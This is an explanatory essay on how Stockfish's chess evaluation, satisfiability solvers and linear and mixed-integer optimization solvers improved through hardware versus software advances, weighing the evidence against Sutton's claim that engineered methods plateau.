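With the other two sets of openings, version 11 finished 207 and 242 points above version 7. The handcrafted program therefore gained an average of 50 to 60 points a year over four years. The evidence for a slowdown is weak. The last step, from version 10 to 11, was the smallest at 31 points, but Computer Chess Index puts it at 29, 61 and 47 points at three different time limits.

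From version 7 to version 11, the slope in the final column stays at about 40 points, although the program gained more than 200 points in strength.

The developers also played successive versions against each other in games that started with ten seconds on the clock and in games six times as long, with the extra time standing in for a faster machine. Version 8 beat version 7 by 96 points in the short games and 100 in the long ones. The leads were 58 and 69 for version 9 over version 8, and 71 and 66 for version 10 over version 9. In total, the three steps were worth 225 points in short games and 235 in long ones, with a margin of error of about 5 points on the difference. The gains from newer versions were therefore slightly larger with more time, whereas Sutton's essay would suggest that they should be smaller.

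### A neural network for ordinary processors

In August 2020 the developers added a neural evaluation called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Shogi (Japanese chess) programmers had used it first. Alpha-beta search evaluates millions of positions a second, and most neural networks are far too slow for that on an ordinary processor. NNUE is fast because it recalculates only what the last move changed.

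The network's inputs are yes-or-no facts about the position, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on e5". Each input combines one of 64 squares for the king, one of ten kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and one of 64 squares for that piece. *NNUE*, an introduction to the method, gives the total as 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs for each side. At most 30 of them can be true at once, because a board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

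The first layer stores a list of 256 learned numbers for each input. The program adds up the lists for the inputs that are true, which gives 256 totals for White's king and another 256 for Black's. When a knight moves to an empty square, the program subtracts the list for the old square and adds the list for the new one, instead of summing as many as 30 lists again. A king move takes more computation because every input for that side depends on the king's square, so the program has to recompute that side's 256 totals.

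In the layout that *Stockfish NNUE* describes, the remaining layers have only about 17,000 weights, compared with some 10 million in the first layer. They reduce the 512 totals to 32 values, then to another 32, and finally to a single score. The arithmetic uses small whole numbers, many of which a modern processor can handle at once. In 2023 the developers switched off the updating trick to measure its effect, and Stockfish lost 46% of its speed and about 68 rating points.

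A training program adjusted the network's weights until the network reproduced the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions. Alpha-beta search then used the network's score as it had used the handcrafted one, which made Stockfish a hybrid of hand-engineered search and learned evaluation.

Combining alpha-beta search with a neural evaluation had looked unpromising in 2017. Silver and colleagues noted that programs of this kind had so far lost to faster ones with handcrafted evaluations. They also argued that alpha-beta carries a network's largest errors up the tree, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages them out.

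Stockfish's announcement of the merge reports that the neural version beat the handcrafted one by 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games on one processor core, and by 89 points over 40,000 longer games on eight cores. Both margins of error were about 2 points. The neural version won although it examined only about half as many positions per second. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, put the gain over Stockfish 11 at more than 100 points and compared it to two years of normal progress.

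Version 12, released a month after the merge, finished 175 points above version 11 in the developers' tournament. That figure overstates the effect of the network because it also includes the developers' other improvements since January.

### Whether the neural version had a steeper curve

Soon after Stockfish 13 appeared, Marco Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* compared the engine's two evaluations at fixed numbers of nodes (positions examined per move). The limits ranged from 1 node to 256 million on a single processor core. The whole project took more than 110,000 games, most of them with limits below 500,000 nodes.

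Below 700 to 800 nodes, the two evaluations were about equally strong, and the handcrafted one was sometimes better. Above that, the neural version was stronger. At very high node counts, it needed only one sixteenth of the nodes to match the handcrafted version, and at 64 million nodes it led by about 100 points. The handcrafted evaluation ran about twice as fast, so Meloni estimated that the neural version would lead by 50 to 60 points at equal thinking time.

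Going from 750 nodes to 64 million takes about 16 doublings. If the neural version's lead grew from nothing to 100 points over that range, it gained on average 6 points more per doubling than the handcrafted version. Sutton's account predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, and the handcrafted version was still improving with more nodes. Meloni's figures imply that doubling its nodes recovered 40 to 50 of the 100 points.

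The test was also unfair to the handcrafted version, because the developers had by then tuned the search for the network. Uski's *Stockfish classical going downhill now* (December 2020) reports a test of 6,440 games in which the then-current Stockfish, with its network switched off, was 20 points weaker than the last version without a network. Another forum member, jhellis3, explained that the more accurate network let the search discard more moves early, which was too aggressive for the handcrafted formula. Perhaps a fifth of Meloni's 100 points therefore came from the search. Meloni was also a single private experimenter who ran only a few hundred games at the highest setting and gives approximate readings from a graph.

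The Computer Chess Index appears to contradict Meloni. In its ratings, the neural version 12's lead over version 11 shrinks as computation increases, from 168 points in games that start with eight seconds on the clock to 105 with one minute and 90 with nearly two and a half minutes.

A test of two later neural versions shows how both findings can be true. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in ten-second games, and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. Yet Stockfish 17's rating lead stayed at about 165 points with one set of openings and fell from 108 to 72 with another. At this level, extra computation adds few rating points to any program, partly because so many games are drawn. An older program can therefore need a growing multiple of the newer one's time to match it, even as the rating gap between them shrinks.

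Whether NNUE made Stockfish's curve steeper therefore depends on the measure. The neural version's advantage grew when measured by how much computation the handcrafted version needed to catch up, but the neural versions gained fewer rating points from extra time, as the final column of the developers' results also shows.

### AlphaZero and thinking time

In 2017, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind made a stronger claim about how quickly ratings rise with thinking time. Their program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and combined a large neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. It played 100 games against Stockfish 8 at a minute a move, winning 28 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. They also plotted each program's rating against its thinking time, and concluded that AlphaZero's search "scaled more effectively with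 thinking time".

Too little memory may have held Stockfish back, particularly at longer thinking times, and so flattened its curve. Stockfish stores results in memory to avoid searching the same position twice, and in this match it had one gigabyte for them. At 70 million positions a second, it would examine 4.2 billion in a minute, which leaves about a quarter of a byte for each. In the developers' later tests of Stockfish 15.1, the program lost 48 points when this memory was cut to one megabyte in games that started with a minute on the clock, and 95 points in games four times as long.

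The 2018 journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), omits the sentence about scaling. It reports a new match with three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaZero's lead was about 52 Elo points, down from 100 in the earlier match. If AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, its lead should have grown in the longer games, although other conditions had also changed.

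The 2018 paper also tested unequal thinking times, but reduced only AlphaZero's. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as long as AlphaZero, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018). AlphaZero therefore needed between 10 and 30 times the thinking time to gain its last 52 Elo points, or about 11 to 16 points per doubling. Extra time added little to AlphaZero's strength at that level, and the experiment did not measure how much it added to Stockfish's.

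Later matches don't suggest that neural programs with Monte Carlo search kept a lasting advantage in long games. Stockfish 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. In October 2019, a Stockfish with a purely handcrafted evaluation beat the neural program AllieStein in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, with 14 wins, 5 losses and 81 draws (Chess for All Ages, *Stockfish Wins TCEC S16; CCC11 Underway*, 2019). Meloni found that at low node counts, Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, gained more from each doubling of nodes than Stockfish 13 did, but its gains shrank sharply above 10,000 nodes a move. Meloni's hardware was too slow to test Leela beyond 100,000 nodes a move.

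### The handcrafted evaluation after the merge

For three years Stockfish contained both evaluations. It used the handcrafted one only when one side was far ahead, because speed mattered more than accuracy in those positions. Reynolds wrote in *Classical Stockfish* (November 2020) that people still occasionally improved the handcrafted evaluation, and expected general improvements in the search to soon make the handcrafted mode stronger than ever.

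The developers deleted the handcrafted evaluation in 2023. In an explanation reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they said they had kept it "in frozen form" hoping it would suggest new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but it had not. The code made up about a quarter of the program. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points.

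That loss of about 2 points reflects how little Stockfish still used the formula, not how well the formula played. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum thread, quotes Stockfish's documentation, which put the handcrafted version about 250 points behind the neural one by then. The gap had been about 90 points at the merge, and it widened while nearly all the work went into the neural version.

Hobbyists have since held tournaments with the networks switched off. In one, listed on a results page with news from February 2025, 23 programs competed, most of them playing 1,100 games each. A port of Stockfish dated August 2020 and Stockfish 16, from June 2023, were both rated 3600, with a margin of error of 9 points. Ben Krik, however, reported in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* that Stockfish 16 without its network was 30 to 40 points stronger in fast games than the last version before NNUE.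 Even that is a small gain for three years, since the handcrafted program had previously gained 50 to 60 points in a single year.

This apparent plateau can't show that handcrafted evaluation had reached a ceiling, because the tournament compared 2020 and 2023 versions that contained almost the same formula. Showing a ceiling would require developers to keep trying to improve the formula with Fishtest's full resources and fail. Those resources had instead gone to the neural networks and the search that served them. For version 15, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, according to Stockfish's release notes, and volunteers' computers played about a billion games in a year.

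Further work on the handcrafted evaluation would probably not have kept it in the lead. In the developers' tournament, Stockfish gained 231 points in the four years up to version 11, then 397 in the 27 months up to version 15, about three times as many per year. This supports the weak version of Sutton's claim, that engineered methods improve too slowly to stay ahead, but not the strong version.

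Stockfish 13 still plays well against other engines when it uses the handcrafted evaluation that Stockfish has since abandoned. In July 2026, Kovaci's *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series* tested it in this form against 50 other engines, most of them newer, in games that started with nine seconds on the clock. It scored 59.6% over 2,000 games, but only 34% against the strongest opponent.

### Human-designed inputs in Stockfish 18 and 19

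People still choose the inputs to Stockfish's network. The release notes for version 18, from January 2026, report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17 and describe new "Threat Inputs", which directly encode the pieces under threat. Version 19, released later in 2026, gained up to another 44 points. Its developers removed redundant threat inputs and added inputs that describe pairs of pawns, according to its release notes.

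Threats and pawn structure were both terms in the handcrafted formula. People defined such features and, with some automatic tuning, set their weights, meaning how much each feature counted. People still define the features, but the weights are now learned in training. For version 18, that training could draw on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero.

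## Logical satisfiability solvers: old programs on new machines

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to set its variables to true or false that makes the whole formula true. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and software. Neural networks have not replaced them the way they replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, and researchers have kept improving them, with annual competitions since 2002. SAT solvers therefore make a good case for studying how a hand-engineered method uses faster machines while people are still working on it.

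A small formula looks like this:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Each bracket is a *clause*, and every clause needs at least one true entry. Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies all three clauses. If no assignment works, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver has to prove it. Three variables have 8 possible assignments, but 50 have more than a million billion. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, yet modern solvers can solve some formulas with millions of variables.

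### From backtracking to clause learning

The leading complete solvers of the early 1990s used backtracking search. They guessed a value for one variable, used *unit propagation* to work out what followed, and guessed again. In unit propagation, if all but one of the entries in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. In the example, guessing that A is true forces C to be true through the second clause, which forces B to be false through the third. If a guess made every entry in some clause false, the solver undid it and tried the opposite value.

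A backtracking solver can reach the same contradiction many times. Suppose a larger formula contains the clauses (not P or not S or T) and (not P or not S or not T), and the solver guesses in turn that P, Q, R and S are true. One clause now requires T to be true and the other requires it to be false. Q and R did not contribute to the contradiction, but a solver that later changes R or Q may set S to true again and repeat the failure.

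*Conflict-driven clause learning*, which the solver Grasp introduced in 1996, avoids the repetition. The solver still guesses a value and propagates the consequences. When it meets a conflict, it traces which guesses caused it, here P and S. It then adds a new clause, (not P or not S), which follows logically from the original formula. It jumps back past R and Q to the point where only P was set, and the new clause immediately forces S to be false. The solver learns clauses by deduction from a single formula, not by fitting to examples, so it counts as an engineered method.

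Programmers later added several techniques that affect how a solver uses its machine. One of them, *watched literals*, was introduced in 2001 by the solver Chaff. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its entries are false, so the solver watches two entries per clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. This avoids many memory accesses. The remaining accesses are much faster if the data are in the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip.

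Clause learning can use a lot of memory because a long search produces a huge number of new clauses, so solvers regularly delete those likely to be least useful. *Restarts*, in which the solver drops all its guesses but keeps its learned clauses, need little extra memory. *Preprocessing* uses processor time to simplify the formula before the search, which can also make it smaller. Many newer solvers keep simplifying during the search.

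### The time-leap results

Fichte and colleagues gave each solver in their contest 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. The old machine was a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor. The new one was a server bought in 2019, with Xeon processors running at 3 gigahertz. They chose it over a computer with a newer processor design partly because its caches were much larger. Both machines ran modern operating systems, so "old software" here means only the solver. These are the numbers of formulas solved:

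| Solver | Year | 1999 machine | 2019 machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSAT | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 118 |

Newer solvers gained more from the new machine. Much of this change had happened by 2008, since the 2008 version of another solver, MiniSat, gained 94, going from 84 to 178.

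Fichte and colleagues remark that Grasp gained almost nothing from the newer machine, but give no reason. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) write in *The SAT Museum* that Grasp's method of choosing the next guess took a lot of computation. That would make Grasp slow on both machines, but does not explain why a faster processor helped so little. The 512-megabyte memory limit might have stopped it on both, although Fichte and colleagues saw very little difference when they gave some of the solvers a gigabyte. Or the formulas Grasp could not solve may have been so hard for it that even the new machine was much too slow.

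Taking the best solver in each position gives a crossed comparison:

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 73 (Grasp) | 93 (siege) |
| New software | 106 (Glucose) | 195 (MapleSAT) |

Of the 122 extra formulas solved, new software alone accounts for 33 and new hardware alone for 20. The other 69, or 57%, are the interaction, the progress that appears only when new software runs on new hardware. Fichte and colleagues did not calculate this figure, but it follows from their results.

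The interaction is so large that it makes little sense to ask whether hardware or software mattered more. New software added 33 formulas on the old machine and 102 on the new one. The new machine added 20 with old software and 89 with new software. The interaction is counted toward whichever change comes second. The original paper found no clear winner. Three years later, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) cited the same experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates". Software leads by only 13 formulas, whether each change comes first (33 against 20) or second (102 against 89).

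### How far to trust the interaction

The limit of 200 formulas can only have reduced the measured interaction. MapleSAT left only five formulas unsolved on the new machine, so the interaction could not have exceeded 74.

The way the formulas vary in difficulty is a more serious concern. If many are about equally hard, two ordinary speed-ups can combine to make a large group of them solvable at once. The counts would then show an interaction even if the new machine sped up old and new solvers equally. The formulas in this set were chosen to follow a bell curve of difficulty. If solving times followed such a curve on a logarithmic scale, and each change multiplied every solver's speed by a fixed factor, the new software on the new machine should have solved about 126 formulas, but it solved 195. A more uneven spread of difficulty could still explain part of the difference.

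Because the comparison uses the best solver in each position, it also does not track any one program from the old machine to the new. Pairing each old solver with each new one and comparing the two on both machines gives nine interactions, all positive, ranging from 26 for siege and Glucose to 115 for Grasp and MapleSAT.

Fichte and colleagues also counted the formulas that at least one solver in each group could solve. The old group solved 87 on the old machine and 124 on the new one, while the new group solved 124 on the old machine and 198 on the new one. By this measure, software alone, hardware alone and the interaction between them each add 37 solved formulas, so the interaction accounts for a third of the total gain instead of more than half.

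The age of the formulas favours new software on the new machine. Most of them come from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, years after the old solvers and the old machine appeared. As Biere and colleagues point out, developers test new solvers on past competition problems, so the solvers of 2016 and 2019 may have been tuned on some of these. Using formulas from the early 1990s would not have fixed this, because Glucose on a modern machine took under a second to solve almost every one that Fichte and colleagues tried.

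Biere and colleagues call the whole experiment "bogus", mainly because some of the answers were wrong. zChaff and Grasp both reported a solution to at least one unsatisfiable formula, and Fichte and colleagues had not checked the solvers' answers. Biere and colleagues found nine conflicting results among the old solvers on the new machine, not counting formulas that only zChaff claimed to solve. They argue that correcting these would make new software look much better. Correcting them could raise or lower the interaction, depending on which machine produced the errors. Even if nine of Grasp's 73 answers on the old machine were wrong and every other count stood, the interaction would still be 60.

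The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers representing several periods in a uniform style, without special hardware tricks. Fichte and colleagues ran them on the same formulas, and the results give some idea of where the interaction comes from. The plain backtracking solver solved 6 formulas on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while the clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. With a preprocessor added, the backtracking solver solved 4 on the old machine and 45 on the new one.

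These results count against Sutton's suggestion that built-in knowledge leaves a program less able to exploit computation. People designed clause learning and preprocessing, and both made faster hardware more useful. Sutton could answer that these techniques are general search methods, since they contain no knowledge of chips or software. Even so, people worked them out by studying how solvers fail.

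### Past winners on one machine

Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who created Grasp, are prominent supporters of the view that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in close to two decades. To test this view, Biere and colleagues collected past competition winners and other important solvers, repaired the code and ran them all on the same type of 2016 processor, allowing 5,000 seconds per formula.

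Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, give results for these and other solvers on several sets of competition problems:

| Solver | Year | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1997 | 7 | 15 | 795 |
| Chaff | 2001 | 47 | 87 | 1,715 |
| SatELite-GTI | 2005 | 148 | 110 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
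| Lingeling | 2014 | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| MapleSAT | 2019 | 245 | 203 | 3,703 |
| Kissat-MAB | 2021 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL | 2023 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

Solvers kept improving. The number of unsolved formulas in the anniversary set fell by 40%, from 2,328 with MiniSat in 2008 to 1,402 with Kissat-MAB in 2021. Biere and colleagues describe slow improvement in most years, with a jump every three to five years. The clearest jump came around 2005, when SatELite-GTI added preprocessing to MiniSat. Whether any later jump was a "breakthrough" depends partly on how the word is defined. None changed the basic method, and solvers still use the clause learning that Grasp introduced.

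The yearly competitions can exaggerate progress. The 2023 winner solved 53 more of the 2023 problems than the 2022 winner did, but 9 fewer of the 2022 problems. Teams submit some of the problems themselves, and Biere and colleagues ask whether several teams had focused on the same kinds of problems in 2023. They acknowledge that they all have a stake in the competition, as entrants or organisers. An earlier study by other researchers used SAT solvers inside programs for a related optimization problem and found that the winners from 2016 to 2020 were better than MiniSat on only two families of problems.

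Because every solver ran on similar hardware, the table shows gains from software. But the hardware was modern, with a memory limit of 127 gigabytes. In the time-leap experiment, switching from old to new software increased the number of formulas solved by about three times as much on the new machine as on the old one. Some of the progress in Biere and colleagues' results would therefore probably disappear on a computer from 1999.

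### What more processors add

Since the 2000s, much of the growth in computing power has come from adding processor cores instead of making each one faster. Clause learning is hard to divide among cores because they have to keep exchanging the clauses they learn. A clause that one core learns may let the others skip most of their work.

In the 2026 competition, the best single-core solver settled 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob. Mallob settled 300 on 32 cores with 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores with 200 seconds each. The 800-core run could use five times as much total computation per formula as the 32-core run and solved only one more, but it did so with a fifth of the time limit. The competition did not test whether 800 cores would have solved many more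 in 1,000 seconds.

### Solvers that language models write

Since 2025, developers have also used computation to improve the solvers' code. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models rewrite whole solvers. It started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each round, one model planned a change and another edited the code. Automatic checks rejected versions that crashed or gave wrong answers, and a cluster of 800 computers ran the rest on the 400 problems from 2024. The results guided the next round.

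After 70 rounds, Yu and colleagues tested the system's solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which the system had not been given before. The best solved 347, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same machines. Testing took most of the computation, about 90,000 processor hours worth $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices, while the language models cost $1,938. The solvers improved fastest in the first five to ten rounds, then more slowly for dozens more.

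People remained important to the result. Yu and colleagues wrote the testing system and the initial rules. In an early trial of 20 rounds without those rules, 7 versions failed and 8 became much slower. The models planned specific programming tasks well but had few ideas about SAT solving, so in the later rounds people chose the broader strategy and left the coding to the models. In one change, the system compressed the lists of watched literals, which saved memory and made better use of the cache.

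In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a language model build a complete solver for a richer kind of logical problem, without any human-written code. The solver was competitive on standard tests, but the model could not make it produce full proofs for all unsatisfiable problems.

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, used such agents to write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas. They gave the agent 80% of each family's formulas and tested its solver on the rest. One solver took about an hour and a half and $37 to produce. Including the time to check the answers, these solvers were on average 5 times as fast as the best of four recent competition winners for each family. They won on 121 families and lost on the other 68.

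Many specialists are fast because they recognise the original problem behind a formula. In one family, the problem is whether a certain number of rooks can fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver works only with the clauses, but the specialist reconstructs the board and proves that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. This approach can fail badly when a family's formulas look different from those the agent saw. On one family, renaming the variables and reordering the clauses of a single formula made the specialist's score 10,000 times worse than the general solver's.

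Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred prototype specialist solvers into one general solver. It won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, apparently the track for satisfiable formulas, but a more conventional solver won overall. The 2026 rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, set up separate categories for solvers that AI had written or tuned and barred them from the regular prizes.

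These solvers are hard to classify as engineered or learned. The finished programs are ordinary code built around explicit rules, but a learned system wrote or rewrote them. Their success weakens one reason for expecting engineered methods to level off, which is that people have too little time to write in all the useful knowledge. It is not yet evidence that the models can replace the researchers who invent the techniques, because Green and colleagues found that the specialist solvers used no new algorithms. The agents had chosen from decades of published work and adapted it to each problem family.

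## Linear and mixed-integer optimization solvers: two kinds of speed-up

An optimization solver searches for the best plan that a set of limits allows. Airlines, power companies and sports leagues use solvers for planning and scheduling. Like satisfiability solvers, they are built on decades of hand-developed mathematics, and their developers are still improving them. Most studies measure how much faster a solver solves the same problem and try to divide the speed-up between better machines and better algorithms.

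### A problem small enough to solve by hand

In a *linear program*, the goal and all the limits are weighted sums of the variables. Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y chairs, with limited wood and labour:

maximize 5x + 4y (profit)

subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 (wood), x + 2y ≤ 6 (labour), and x, y ≥ 0

The best answer is 3 tables and 1.5 chairs, for a profit of 21. A *mixed-integer program* also requires some or all of the variables to be whole numbers. Suppose the workshop can't sell half a chair. Rounding down to 3 tables and 1 chair earns 19, but making 4 tables and no chairs earns 20.

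The allowed plans in the linear version form a polygon with four corners, one of which is always optimal. The *simplex method*, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. Here it could go from (0, 0) to (4, 0) to (3, 1.5). *Barrier methods*, also called interior-point methods, approach the best plan through the inside of the polygon and solve a large system of equations at each step. A procedure called *crossover* then moves the result to an exact corner.

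For the whole-number version, solvers use *branch and bound*. They first solve the linear program, which shows that no plan can earn more than 21. Its solution has 1.5 chairs, which is not allowed, so they split the problem into two cases. The best profit is 18 with y ≥ 2 and 20.67 with y ≤ 1. The second case has 3.33 tables, so they split it again. The best profit is then 19 with at most 3 tables and 20 with at least 4. Together, these five linear programs, the *nodes* of the search tree, prove that 20 is the best possible profit.

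Real trees can have millions of nodes, and most progress has come from making them smaller. *Heuristics* look for a good whole-number plan early. If one had found the plan worth 20 at the start, the solver could have dropped the case y ≤ 1 without splitting it, leaving a tree of three nodes. The upper bound for that case was 20.67, and a whole-number plan earns a whole-number profit, so no such plan there could earn more than 20.

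*Cutting planes* are extra constraints that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Adding an eighth of the wood constraint to a quarter of the labour constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum is too, so x + y ≤ 4. With that constraint added, the linear program's best answer is 4 tables and no chairs. This answer is already in whole numbers, so the solver can stop at the first node.

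*Presolve* simplifies a problem before the search. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives an example that branch and bound alone can never finish: maximize x + y + z, where 2x + 2y ≤ 1, z = 0, and x and y can be any integers. The best value is 0, but some branch always has a bound of 0.5 because one variable can increase as the other decreases. Presolve can halve the constraint to x + y ≤ 0.5 and round the limit down to 0, which solves the problem. A customer's model with only 51 variables had the same flaw. After 1.4 days and 32 million nodes, neither the best solution nor the bound had changed, and a faster computer would only have added more nodes to the search tree.

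In another of Bixby's examples, a supply-chain problem, the 1997 version of the solver CPLEX needed 489,870 nodes. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and needed 12 nodes.

### Solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020 on the same modern desktop computer, taking the fastest result from each generation for each problem. The older solvers were CPLEX, Xpress and, for linear programs only, MOSEK. The newer ones were later versions of these, plus Gurobi and, for linear programs, COPT. On the 56 linear programs that both generations finished within 24 hours, the new solvers were about 9 times as fast. On 105 mixed-integer programs they were about 50 times as fast, or 22% faster each year.

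To isolate the effect of hardware, Koch and colleagues ran CPLEX 7's barrier method on 33 linear programs, using both an 870-megahertz Pentium III and the modern 3.6-gigahertz machine. The modern machine was 21 times as fast on average, with a range from 16 to 47. They also tested a simplex routine for network problems that had probably not changed in two decades, since the versions in CPLEX 7 and CPLEX 12 took exactly the same number of steps and ran equally fast on the same computer. It ran 20 times as fast on the modern machine, but only about 10 times as fast when other programs were competing for memory. Clock speed had risen only four- or fivefold, so much of the gain came from other improvements, such as faster memory.

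Multiplying the hardware and software factors gives total speed-ups of about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer programs. The study tested only three of the four combinations of old and new solvers and machines, because the 2020 solvers would not run on the old 32-bit machine. It therefore can't measure an interaction between hardware and software. Some of that interaction may be included in the software factor, since the new solvers could use eight processor cores while most of the old ones used one.

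The averages also hide enormous differences. These four mixed-integer problems compare old solvers on the Pentium III with new solvers on the modern machine:

| Problem | Total speed-up | Seconds, old | Seconds, new | Nodes, old | Nodes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 57 | 198 | 3.50 | 467,454 | 192,719 |
| air05 | 209 | 440 | 2.11 | 1,961 | 2,189 |
| qiu | 935 | 1,393 | 1.49 | 36,452 | 4,434 |
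| neos1171737 | 43,725 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 28,354 | 1 |

If hardware contributed a factor of 20 to each problem's speed-up, software contributed a factor of about 3 for mas76 and 2,200 for neos1171737. The new solvers still search a tree nearly half as big as before on mas76, but they no longer search at all on neos1171737. The tree for air05 did not shrink, so its software factor of about 10 must have come from processing each node faster.

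Giving the old solvers more time let them solve few additional problems. In the whole study, only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours. Going from 2 to 24 hours is about 3.6 doublings of computation, so each doubling added roughly four problems. The old solvers failed to solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection, the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, within 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers finished 123 of those 149 in under ten minutes, and all but two in under an hour.

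A fixed version of a solver comes close to the plateau that Sutton described. It gets the full benefit of a faster machine on problems it can already solve, but very little on the rest. The field as a whole continued to improve because people kept finding ways to shrink the search trees.

### How to get almost any speed-up factor

When an old solver fails to finish, nobody knows how long it would have needed. A common convention is to count the time limit as its running time, or to multiply the limit by 10 or 100 as a penalty. Koch and colleagues applied these rules to the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark and got the following "speed-ups":

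| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | 10 times the limit | 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The solvers are the same in every cell. Koch and colleagues therefore reported the factor of 50 only for problems that both generations could solve and counted the 149 separately.

Even the factor of 50 depends on the choice of problems. Koch and colleagues left out problems that were too quick to time properly, which tends to raise the average. Benchmark collections also favour problems that were hard for earlier solvers, and developers tune new solvers on them. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, call this overfitting "the elephant in the room". They cite work in which merely adjusting the settings of an old version of CPLEX to the public benchmarks gave it the best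 performance.

### Earlier measurements and Grötschel's example

Robert Bixby, who developed CPLEX and later co-founded Gurobi, found that from 1987 to 2001 faster machines and better algorithms each sped up linear programming about 1,000-fold. Together they cut a year's computation to about 30 seconds.

Later studies of CPLEX, summarized by Koch and colleagues, found smaller average gains for mixed-integer programs. Software improvements made the solver 12 times faster on these problems between 1997 and 2002, and another 4.7 times faster by 2012. The gains were much larger on hard problems, averaging 528-fold on those that had taken the 1997 version more than 27 hours.

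Two estimates of CPLEX's speed-up over almost the same period differ by a factor of more than 400. Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions and found an average speed-up of 68. Bixby gives 29,530 for 1991 to 2008, apparently using the same collection of 1,852 problems. Bixby multiplied the speed-ups from each version to the next, while Lodi compared the first and last versions directly. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, against 67% for the 2007 version. Lodi's comparison therefore probably missed much of the gain, because the time the 1991 version would have needed for the remaining problems is unknown.

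By 2017, Bixby put the total software speed-up since 1991 at a factor of 1.3 million, and estimated that modern software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a modern machine. Bixby does not describe running this comparison, and the figure of 300 appears to be the software gain divided by an estimate of the hardware gain. The satisfiability contest did run both combinations, and they finished nearly level.

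The most quoted example comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A US federal report, which Cook quotes in a blog post, describes a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The report attributes a factor of 1,000 of this speed-up to faster processors and a factor of 43,000 to better algorithms.

Bixby's slides show where these numbers probably came from. In 2002, Bixby started running the first version of CPLEX, released in 1988, on a production-planning model with 1.6 million variables. It took 29.8 days on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4. On the same kind of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the first version. That software speed-up was measured, but the 82 years was extrapolated by multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, on the assumption that a 1988 computer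 would be 1,000 times slower.

It is also a single, unusually favourable case. The solver became about 90 times faster on this model between the 1997 and 2003 versions. Across 677 linear programs, the average speed-up from 1997 to 2001 was only 2.3-fold, although it exceeded 20-fold for models with more than 500,000 constraints.

### Hardware that old programs can't use

Extra cores do almost nothing for an old program unless programmers redesign its algorithm to split the work among them. An old 32-bit program also can't use more than 4 gigabytes of memory, however much the computer has.

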